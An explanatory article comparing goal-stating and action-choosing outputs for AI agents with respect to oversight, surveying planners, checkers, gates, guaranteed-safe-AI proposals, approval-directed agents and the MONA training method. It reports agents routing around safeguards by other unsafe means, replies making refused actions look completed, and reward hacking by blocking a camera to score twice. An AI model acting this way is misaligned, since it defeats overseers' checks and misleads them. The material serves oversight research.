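# Stating goals or choosing actions: which output makes an AI agent easier to oversee and correct

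## What it means to state a goal instead of choosing actions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by acting on an environment, such as the files on a computer, a web browser or a warehouse robot. Most agents are now built around a large language model, whose decisions can take two forms. Imperative output is an action, or a sequence of actions, that other software carries out as given. Declarative output describes the state of affairs that should hold, without listing steps. A separate program with fixed rules then finds the steps or checks whether the description has come true. The choice of form affects what a person can read before the agent acts, what they must change when something goes wrong, and how much they must specify beforehand.

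*From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from office software. To turn the background of every slide in a presentation blue, an agent using the ordinary graphical interface has to make six clicks in order: "Design", "Format Background", "Solid fill", "Fill Color", "Blue", "Apply to All". The paper introduces an interface for language models that accepts the last two names alone, and its software works out how to reach those controls. To move a scrollbar, the agent states that it should be at 80%, and the software drags it there. The scrollbar is the clearer example of stating a goal, because "Blue" followed by "Apply to All" still names two controls to press, which is closer to a shortened list of actions than to a description of blue slides. The boundary is not always sharp, and one system can be declarative about some things and imperative about others.

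### The vocabulary, on a full disk

Suppose an agent looks after a server whose disk is full, and an administrator asks it to free at least 50 GB. Four actions are open to it:

| Action | Space freed |
|---|---|
| Clear a cache | 15 GB |
| Delete old logs | 20 GB |
| Compress an archive | 25 GB |
| Delete the only backup | 60 GB |

A cache holds temporary copies that programs can rebuild, and logs record past activity, so the administrator wouldn't miss either very much, but losing the only backup would be more serious.

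A *state* is a description of everything the system records about a situation at one moment. Here it consists of four yes-or-no facts, one for each action, such as whether the agent has cleared the cache, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. An *action* changes one state into another. A *goal condition* is a formal pass-or-fail test of an end-state, in this case whether at least 50 GB is free.

In the standard notation, used in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), F is the set of all facts that could hold, and a state is the subset of F that does hold. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions that transforms the initial state I into a state that satisfies the goal condition G. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, so nobody can go through the states of a real server one by one. On the disk, the agent can succeed without a wasted action in only two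 ways. It can delete the backup, or it can do all three of the other things in any order, since any two of them free at most 45 GB.

An *engine* is a program with fixed rules and no language model that finds steps to a goal, checks a result, or does both. The *specification* is the goal condition the engine must achieve plus any constraints it must respect, such as "the backup still exists". A *side effect* is a change to the world that the specification neither requires nor forbids. The engine also needs a *world model*, a description of what is true now and what each action changes. A plan is correct only relative to that description. If someone has already compressed the archive but the world model still lists it as uncompressed, the three-action plan will free 35 GB and fall short of the goal.

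A goal condition in this sense applies to the end-state. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions leading there, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on in *General agents contain world models*. They state goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about order and time. Such a goal can require that something hold now, next or eventually, that one thing come before another, or that the agent take a particular action. An agent that deletes the backup and later restores it from somewhere else passes any test of the final state, even if the server had no protection for an hour. Only a condition on the trajectory would catch this.

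Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and numerical feedback, comes with two further terms. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. (Wang and colleagues use the same word for the decision about what to do, as opposed to how; here it has the reinforcement-learning sense.) A *reward* is a number attached to states or actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the aim as choosing the policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards:

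V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. A reward need not behave like a goal condition. Fifty gigabytes pass the administrator's test, and a further sixty add nothing. Under a reward of one point per gigabyte, the best policy takes all four actions, backup included, unless the designer has also attached a large enough penalty to losing the backup.

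Finally, *corrigibility* means not resisting being stopped, corrected or given a new goal. If the administrator interrupts halfway and asks the agent to leave the logs alone, a corrigible agent does so, even though the disk is still too full.

### Where the distinction comes from

Programmers distinguished between stating a goal and choosing actions long before there were language models. To list the customers in one city who owe money, a programmer can write a loop that goes through the records one at a time, checks the city and the balance, and keeps each record that matches on both. Or the programmer can write a database query that describes the records to return and leaves the order of operations to the database software. Kowalski (1979) generalized this distinction in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*. He argued that an algorithm has a logic component, which is the knowledge used to solve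 the problem, and a control component, which is the strategy for using that knowledge. Improving the control can make the program faster without changing the logic. Kowalski credited Edgar Codd with arguing for the same division in databases, between a part that defines the logic of the data and a part that stores and retrieves the data.

An even earlier proposal for instructing an intelligent machine this way is the advice taker, a program McCarthy (1959) described in *Programs with Common Sense*, whose behaviour people could improve just by telling it things. McCarthy observed that people instruct computers mostly in imperative sentences, but instruct one another mainly in declarative sentences that describe the situation, with a few imperatives for what they want. In his account, imperatives give the machine a ready-made procedure, which it can run faster, and the instructor need not assume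 that it has any previous knowledge. Declaratives let the machine use what it already knows and the logical consequences of what it is told. They also depend less on their order and on the machine's prior state, so an instructor can add an afterthought without knowing much about the program's internal state. This is an argument that declaratives make a machine easier to correct, although McCarthy offered it as an expectation about a program that nobody had yet built.

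*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planner for robot research that gave automated planning much of its present form. For each action, the programmer writes a name, the preconditions under which the action is possible, and lists of the statements it makes true and the statements it makes false. The planner assumes that everything else stays the same, so the programmer doesn't have to write, for every robot movement, that each box in the building stayed where it was. But if the programmer forgets to list an effect, the planner plans as though that effect did not occur. Planners today commonly take their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which keeps this scheme. One file describes the actions, and another gives the objects, the initial state and the goal.

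### What the person tells the agent, and what the agent tells the engine

A goal can be stated when a person gives the agent a task or when the agent passes something on for execution, and discussions often confuse the two. The person's request and the agent's output can differ in form. An administrator may ask only for 50 GB and may well have an agent that issues commands one after another. Another administrator may dictate a step, "compress the archive", which the agent turns into the condition that the archive be compressed and hands to a configuration tool. McCarthy was writing about what people say to the machine. The clicks and scrollbars that Wang and colleagues discuss are part of the agent's output, after a person has made a request in ordinary words. Evidence that declarative output helps there does not show that people find goals easier to give than steps.

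To state a goal formally, an agent must translate the person's request into a specification that a planner can solve. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a 2026 paper on writing planning problems from ordinary language, says this is attractive because, once a correct formal model exists, interpreting the request is separate from solving the planning problem. But a planner can solve a well-formed specification and still produce a plan that doesn't do what the person asked, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out. A planner's acceptance of a specification therefore doesn't prove that it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the person asked for.

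An example in Nilsson and Fikes shows how easily meaning shifts when a task is translated into a formal goal, though they did not use it for this purpose. The task is to push a box to place b. The formal goal is ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some box u is at b. This goal doesn't require pushing. The robot may use any box and may carry it, and if a box is already at b, the goal is met before the robot moves. The person who gave the task might accept all of this, but the formula doesn't show whether they would.

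The form of a language model's output is a design choice. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) prompts a language model either for a plan directly or for a formal program in one of several languages, including PDDL. Comparisons of the two approaches need care. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a small Llama model, which writes PDDL for a planner called Fast Downward, with proprietary models that write action sequences without a planner. The small model with its planner did best in all three test domains, but the paper cautions that this is not a like-for-like test of the models' skill at writing specifications, because the score reflects the model and the planner together.

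### Finding the steps and checking the result

Engines differ in how much of the work they do. A planner turns a specification into steps, while a checker only evaluates a finished result or a proposed plan. Jiang and colleagues use a planner to turn a problem file into a plan and a validator named VAL to test whether a plan reaches the goal. A validator can also test a plan that a language model wrote unaided, so imperative output can be checked too, provided somebody has written down a goal condition.

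Nilsson and Fikes separated theorem proving from the search for actions to make planning faster. An earlier system by Cordell Green had treated the whole problem as one theorem to prove, so it searched for the steps and for a proof that the goal held at the same time. STRIPS used its theorem prover only to check facts about a single state of the world (whether the robot could take an action or had reached the goal) and used a separate search to choose actions.

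If a planner finds the steps, the language model chooses none of them, and a reviewer can study the planner's rules once and rely on them afterwards. A checker only tests the result, so something else has to choose the steps, usually the language model, as when a coding agent keeps editing a program until the tests pass. The reviewer then knows whether the result passed but has no assurance about what the agent did along the way. Tools that manage cloud servers both choose the steps and check the result. They compare the declared state with the actual one, act to remove the difference, and compare again, in a loop that engineers call *reconciliation*.

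### What a reviewer can inspect

A person who oversees an agent has up to three things to look at: the specification, the plan and the outcome. On the disk, an agent with imperative output might produce this:

`clear_cache, delete_old_logs, compress_archive`

An agent with declarative output might produce this:

`free_space >= 50 GB`

The reviewer can judge each command in the list separately and would have noticed `delete_backup` at once. To check whether the list does the job, the reviewer has to add 15, 20 and 25. The list includes neither its purpose nor what the agent will do next if compression saves less than expected. Review would also be harder with four thousand commands, or if the agent revealed each command only when it was about to run it.

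The declarative line is easy to compare with the request because it repeats it almost word for word, but it doesn't mention the backup. Nine of the sixteen possible end-states pass the test, and in eight of those the backup is gone. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will delete the backup, because that takes one action and the harmless route takes three. A reviewer can add the constraint `backup_exists`, which leaves only the harmless route, but they have to think of this risk themselves.

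If the engine displays the plan before anything runs, that reviewer can read it too and would see `delete_backup` as easily as in the imperative case. But a reviewer who must read every plan saves little effort by having a specification, and much of the appeal of declarative output is the hope that reading the specification will be enough.

The outcome comes last, and here it is a poor guide because both routes free exactly 60 GB. A reviewer who checks only the free space can't tell which route the agent took, and one who also looks for the backup may find that it no longer exists.

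### Three views

Some researchers want agents to state goals and leave execution to an engine. Wang and colleagues support this approach on grounds of reliability. They give the language model the decisions that require understanding the task and leave the rest to deterministic software. A further argument, for oversight, is that a specification is shorter than the behaviour it produces and easier to amend.

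Others think the danger lies in pursuing end-states at all. An agent that selects whatever actions lead to its goal may also select ways around a person trying to stop it, since it won't reach the goal if it is stopped. On this view, an overseer does better to judge each action on its own merits.

One could also hold that goals and behaviour are two ways of writing the same thing. Richens and colleagues describe relations that could support this view, though they were not arguing about output formats. Planning takes a goal and a world model and yields a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Their theorem recovers a world model from a policy and its goals. If one description can be converted into another this way, the choice of format may matter mainly for what people can easily read.

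Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the formal goal matches the request and whether a person who reads a short specification can safely skip the long program or proof that satisfies it. Other questions are what happens to the things the goal leaves out, and what happens to the plan when the world model is wrong. Agents that work until a check passes may do little more than satisfy the check, and it is also an open question whether an agent pursuing an end-state will accept correction before reaching it.

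## The case for stating goals and leaving execution to an engine

An agent has to work out what a person wants, which takes a grasp of language and context. It also has to calculate, for example to find the menu that leads to a button or to add up how much space three deletions will free. Supporters of declarative output would leave the interpretation to the language model and the calculation to a program with fixed rules, because they think a model shouldn't guess at something a program can compute.

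A longer sequence of clicks gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each click right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes n clicks without a mistake with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is about 74% for the six clicks that turn a set of slides blue and 90% for two clicks. Real clicks aren't independent, and an agent that opens the wrong menu can often back out, so actual success rates will differ.

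A goal can also be much shorter than the plan that achieves it, which makes it easier to review. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 wrote for a standard puzzle about moving passengers by lift. The goal in such a puzzle is a list of passengers who must reach their floors. A building manager could read that list, but hardly anyone would check all 1,729 steps of the plan.

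An engine also has fewer actions available to it than a language model with access to a command line. A planner, for example, chooses only among the actions in its world model, so if an administrator leaves `delete_backup` out of that model, no plan will contain it. The language model can issue any command, including one that nobody thought to forbid. When an engine does something unwanted, a reviewer can usually trace the action to a particular rule or a line in the specification and change it.

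All this suggests that declarative output should make agents easier to oversee and correct, as well as more reliable. Most experiments so far have measured only reliability.

### Office software without the clicking

Wang and colleagues argue that graphical interfaces suit people but are a poor fit for language models. People recognise a button more easily than they remember a command, and they can adjust a mouse three to five times a second. A model can read a list of thousands of commands, but it is weaker at reading a screen, and each round of looking and acting takes it from ten seconds to two minutes or more. Their Declarative Model Interface (DMI) replaces most clicking and dragging with three kinds of request, which they call primitives. An *access* request names a control for the software to find and click. A *state* request gives the condition a control should be in, such as a scrollbar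 at 80%. An *observation* request gets information as text, such as the full contents of a spreadsheet cell, so the model doesn't have to read it off the screen.

Access requests require a map of the application, which a separate program builds beforehand by clicking through it and recording which controls appear after each click. The maps for Word, Excel and PowerPoint each contain more than 4,000 controls. A control's effect can depend on the route to it. In Word, choosing blue through "Font Color" changes the letters, while choosing it through "Outline Color" changes their outline. The software therefore removes loops from the map and copies or splits off shared branches until each request corresponds to a single route. The language model receives a trimmed map of 1,000 to 2,000 controls and replies with the ones to use, as in `visit(["Blue", "Apply to All"])` for the blue slides. If the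 model also lists the intermediate menus, the software discards them and follows its own route.

Wang and colleagues tested DMI on 27 Office tasks from OSWorld-W, a Windows benchmark for agents that operate computers. They compared UFO-2, a Microsoft agent that used the graphical interface, with the same agent plus DMI. Each version attempted every task three times, with a limit of 30 steps (calls to the language model) per attempt.

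| Language model | Success, clicking only | Success with DMI | Steps, clicking only | Steps with DMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 44.4% | 74.1% | 8.16 | 4.61 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 23.5% | 40.7% | 8.42 | 5.52 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 17.3% | 43.2% | 7.14 | 4.43 |

In the main setting, GPT-5 with medium reasoning, success rose by 29.6 percentage points and steps fell by 43.5%. The step counts cover only successful runs, which might mislead if the two versions succeeded on different tasks, but the drop was about as large (7.94 to 4.60) on the tasks that every version solved. A map of the controls was not enough by itself. When GPT-5 had the map but still had to click, it succeeded 42.0% of the time, slightly less often than without the map.

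Those percentages correspond to 45 failures in 81 runs with clicking alone and 21 with DMI. At least 21 of the 45 came from errors in finding or operating controls. Misunderstandings caused 80.9% of the 21 failures with DMI. The agent misread the task in 52.4% of those 21 failures and misread what a control does in 28.6%. For example, the "subscript" option in Word's "Find and Replace" dialog applies to the whole search field, even if the user has selected only part of it. An engine doesn't help with such mistakes, because it carries out mistaken requests as reliably as correct ones.

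The experiment measured success, steps and time, but not unwanted changes to documents, so it is weak evidence about safety. Fixed rules can cause unwanted changes too. When the control DMI needs isn't in the current window, DMI closes that window by pressing "OK" if it can, then "Close", and "Cancel" only as a last resort. This tends to keep any edits made in the window, whether or not the agent wanted them. Still, a reviewer can find this rule by reading the code once, and a programmer can change it in one place. A similar tendency in a language model would be harder to find and remove.

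The results are also weaker evidence for stating goals than the interface's name suggests, because access requests are close to a shortened list of actions, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from them rather than from state requests. The results do suggest a practical advantage for review, though. In over 61% of the successful runs with DMI, the agent did the core of the task in a single call, which a person could have read in full before it ran. An agent that clicks can't specify its actions that early, because many of the controls it will need aren't on the screen yet.

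DMI has limits even in its own field. The agent goes back to ordinary clicking for freehand drawing and unexpected error messages. Web pages change too often to map in advance, and each new application takes about a day and a half of manual preparation.

### A language model that proposes and critics that check

DMI's engine executes requests, but Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, wanted engines mainly to check plans. They argued that language models could neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. It did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced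 them.

Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. It converts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether every action is possible when its turn comes or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters of style and preference, and these may themselves be language models.
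4. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the system runs out of attempts.

Every plan the loop returns is *sound*, meaning correct by the hard critics' standards. The loop is *complete*, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, only if the language model eventually proposes a correct one. With VAL as the critic, success rose within 15 rounds to 82% in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and to 70% in a delivery puzzle. It reached only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, but in the other 90% of cases the system returned no plan, which is usually better than returning a bad one.

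In this scheme, experts help build the critics' models once for each domain, and users clarify what they want once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop itself because being in it would take too much of their time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may end up supplying the answer.

By the definitions used so far, the language model's output in LLM-Modulo is imperative, since it lists actions. The declarative parts are the goal and constraints that the critics test. Kambhampati and colleagues object to using a language model only to translate requests for a planner. They argue that planning languages restrict the problems one can state and that critics are easier to combine than planners. Their work supports having an engine, but it doesn't support making the agent state only goals.

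### What remains of the argument now that models can plan

Language models can now plan. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition and gave them to language models and classical planners. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a further test, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, which removes clues for a language model but makes no difference to a planner.

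| System | Problems solved, normal names | Problems solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

These problems are much harder than the ones that prompted the earlier pessimism, with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a common older benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle despite the random names, so memory may have helped. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in each of those it solved at most four fewer problems with random names than without them. Its results varied widely by domain. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, while the best planner solved 31, but it solved only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34.

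Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at whether plans were as short as possible. Their Blocksworld problems ask for certain blocks, buried in different towers, to go into one new tower. The shortest plan has a known length:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

Here T is the set of wanted blocks, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b. Removing a covering block takes two actions, and so does moving each wanted block except the one at the bottom of the new tower. If three wanted blocks have three, two and zero blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions. The two classical planners in the test had difficulty at about 25 wanted blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for more than 100. When each tower contained two wanted blocks, Gemini's valid plans were about 25–35%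 longer than necessary.

Planning remains hard when an agent has to discover which tools it needs. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests agents on very large tool collections, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.06% and most other models stayed below 60%. The benefit of a planner varies by model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models that plan directly with the same models writing PDDL. Writing PDDL raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and took GPT-5.4 to 100% on three of four tasks. It made almost no difference for Gemini-3-flash, which already averaged 97%.

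So an engine is no longer needed to find the steps, but the case for checking them is stronger. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and threw out the invalid ones, so a language model and a checker together solved the 245 problems in the table. Without the checker, a user would have received the invalid plans too. Bohnet and colleagues found that as problems grew, Gemini 3 Pro went straight from perfect plans to failure, so a user can't count on a gradual decline in quality as a warning.

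Another reason to keep an engine is that it needs less computing power. A classical planner typically solves a problem within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the comparison, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Classical planners can also guarantee the shortest plan when they finish. Corrêa and colleagues know of no purely generative method that guarantees this, even though a model may find the shortest plan.

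Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote that comparison, said in an invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), held at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". He would have it build parts of a planner instead. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that models write a solver for a whole family of problems, which people can verify once and then run with little compute. In the Blocksworld problems above, for example, if a formula gives the length of the shortest plan, a short program can produce the plan, and a reviewer can check that program instead of each long list of moves.

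### Showing, telling and enforcing

An engine can also keep a record of what an agent has done and refuse actions that break the rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much this helps. Their agent manages a purchasing project over a 44-turn conversation. A brief lists the steps, such as obtaining an insurance certificate, and which steps depend on others. The user asks for steps out of order and cancels one halfway through. To test the agent, the user also makes two requests too early and twice mentions a finished step without ordering a repeat. An episode is a *strict success* only if the agent carries out every required step exactly as often as it should, and does nothing else.

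The researchers varied how the agent learned the state of the project. In the weakest version, the agent had only the brief and the conversation so far. Another version added an accurate checklist at every turn. In a third, a program turned the state into an instruction for the agent, such as "already done". The strongest version kept those instructions and added a gate that prevented work from being recorded on a step that was blocked, cancelled or already finished. The table gives the share of strict successes for Qwen3-235B, an open model, on ten-step projects.

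| What the agent received | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Instruction at each turn | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Instruction and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 |

One episode shows why the checklist helped so little. The agent had already obtained the insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again. The agent said that the checklist marked this step as done, then repeated the step.

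The 0.98 mostly measures the gate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a trivial program with no memory, which tries to carry out every request it receives, would score 0.99 behind the same gate. This is useful to someone overseeing an agent because, on these rules, the result hardly depends on whether the agent obeys. The gate's advantage over instructions alone shrinks when the model reasons at each turn. Part of the advantage also depends on the scoring, which counts a step as repeated if the agent quotes the step's completion code and order number while refusing to do it. Under a more lenient count, the advantage is no longer statistically significant.

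The gate depends on the accuracy of its record, which a language model builds from the brief. Another call to the model matches each request to a step. Deliberately adding errors to the record lowered success to 0.72 with about 0.8 errors per episode and to 0.06 with about 6.5. Rewording the users' requests lowered the gate's score from 1.00 to 0.78, because the matching call sometimes picked the wrong item. A gate can stop an action, but it can't make the agent perform one it has left out.

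Outside this purpose-built test, the results were mixed. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 0.39 to 0.54 but made no difference for a smaller model that rarely broke the airline's rules. On a benchmark where the agent must recognise from free text when to act, showing the record worked at least as well as enforcing it. The smaller model tested there scored 0.55 with a gate that enforced the matching step's judgement and 0.63 with the transcript alone. Enforcement seems to help when mistakes are frequent and a program can identify them from the record.

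Users can also mistake refused actions for completed ones, which makes oversight harder. In one set of runs, the gate refused 86 actions, and the agent's replies made 70 of them look completed. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn removed the problem.

Blocking some unsafe actions with a gate may also push an agent towards others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on agents that handle customer transactions. The safeguards stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The finding comes from a single study that nobody has yet replicated. It is a reason to specify conditions for the whole task as well as which single actions to refuse.

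### Guarantees about a whole system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees of that broader kind. A system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model doesn't have to describe everything, but it should include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. In the full-disk example, suppose compressing the archive might free anything from 10 to 25 GB. A cautious model allows for the whole range. Clearing the cache, deleting the logs and compressing the archive might then free only 45 GB in total, so nobody could certify that they will reach 50 GB.

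The safety specification says which behaviour is acceptable, for instance that a backup must exist at every moment. The verifier then works out whether the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes. The strongest result is a proof that it always does. A weaker but still useful one is an upper limit on the chance of a violation. In symbols, for a system π, a world model M and a specification φ:

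P(π violates φ in M) ≤ ε

If ε is one in a million, the system will break the specification at most once in a million runs on average, provided the world behaves as M describes. Designers who are unsure which world model is right can use a set of models, or a distribution over them, instead of one.

With this approach, people no longer have to trust the agent's claim that its plan is safe, or follow its reasoning, but they do have to trust the world model, the specification and the verifier. If the specification left out the backup, or the model got the effect of a command wrong, the guarantee would be valid but would not show that the plan was safe.

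### What the UK's programme is paying for

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits while they did tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising a clinical trial.

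ARIA has since dropped that aim. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the speed of progress in frontier AI. Nora Ammann adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools, and Ammann later took over from Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, although projects already under way will run to their scheduled end. The programme is no longer set up to find out whether a gatekeeper could control a power grid, though these changes don't show that gatekeepers don't work.

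The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce software and other designs with mathematical proofs of correctness. Much of the money goes into an open-source toolkit for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents and work at Birmingham on certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a property of a system, such as stability, and is much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI can therefore search for certificates that a small, trusted program then checks.

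The applications now centre on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams, which will each receive roughly £2.5–3.5 million to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Other teams will then try to break it. This would test the approach on real software that agents helped to write, but it wouldn't test whether the approach can control what agents do while they run.

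As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects the remaining risk to lie in what people have to write and approve themselves: "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people write and audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions before they sign off.

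## The case for judging actions one at a time

An administrator who forgets to say in a specification that the backup must be kept would still object if an agent proposed deleting it. For this reason, some researchers would rather have overseers judge actions than describe acceptable end-states.

Supporters of judging actions one at a time worry about rewarding only the end result. If an administrator trains an agent by rewarding it for free disk space at the end of the day, every sequence of commands that frees enough space earns the same reward. Training then determines which sequence the agent learns, and it may be one that the administrator would have rejected or wouldn't have understood.

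Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, researchers at Google DeepMind, give several reasons why one action is easier to judge than a long plan. A single action offers fewer ways to tamper with a sensor or mislead the person judging it. A long plan can use its early steps to create a situation nobody has seen before, where human judgement is less reliable. Designers can also keep each step small, so a misjudged step does little harm. This safeguard depends on designers getting the size right, since a single command can delete the only backup.

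### Doing what the overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked this idea into a design in *Approval directed agents* (2014). An agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and he takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* compares this with a goal-directed design, in which people write down a utility function U that scores outcomes:

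Approval-directed: choose the action a that maximises V(a)

Goal-directed: choose the action a that maximises E[U(outcome of a)]

V(a) is the extent to which the operator would, on reflection, consider a to be a good action. (Unlike the V(π) of reinforcement learning, it rates a single action.)

An approval-directed agent can still do things that pay off later, because Hugh should rate actions higher if he expects them to have better consequences. Clearing the cache doesn't free enough disk space by itself, but Hugh can see that it helps and rates it well. The agent relies on Hugh's foresight, so in chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could find better ones.

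Hugh also has to rate with care. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating a fatal mistake far below an overcautious one. If driving onto a failing bridge scored −1,000, the expected rating of crossing would fall to about −9. Hugh can also reserve high ratings for cases where Arthur knows that the bridge is safe.

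The main argument for judging actions one at a time is that overseers' mistakes should be easier to notice and correct. If Hugh, the overseer, is bored and rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur, the agent, to do sloppy work, which Hugh would soon notice. An agent with a wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the problem, because people who noticed it would change the goal. Christiano also expects an approval-directed agent to help repair its own design if Hugh would approve of the repairs.

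### Limited overseers and hidden goals

Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits Arthur's decisions. If Hugh can't tell a good move from a bad one, he might seem to gain little from having Arthur.

Christiano has several replies. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents without spending time on each decision. Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if Hugh had hours to think and the help of assistants and powerful computers. Hugh can also judge the smaller decisions that lead to the final one, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore. Many sensible small decisions may add up to much better play than his own. Finally, each agent can help people oversee a more capable successor.

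These replies make the overseer stronger, but also make the agent depend on predictions of judgements that nobody has made. Christiano offers a partial answer: when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes have Arthur consult him in person, even if Arthur already knows the answer. That would catch some cases where Arthur is wrong about what Hugh wants.

A further objection is that Arthur might pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh well. Christiano suggested making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent this way. He was more pessimistic about methods that search through possible agents and select them by their behaviour alone, because an agent that earns approval in every test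 might not seek it elsewhere.

### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a training method in *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer wouldn't want. They targeted hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are useless without each other.

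In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

where r is the reward and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An action therefore gets credit for everything it leads to. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

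In Camera Dropbox, one of the test environments, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. If this takes 15 extra steps, the agent gains 1 point and loses only 0.15. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the blocking move with part of that gain, so the agent learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the same move earns −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it. An overseer who sees no use in blocking the camera gives the move no approval, even without recognising it as cheating.

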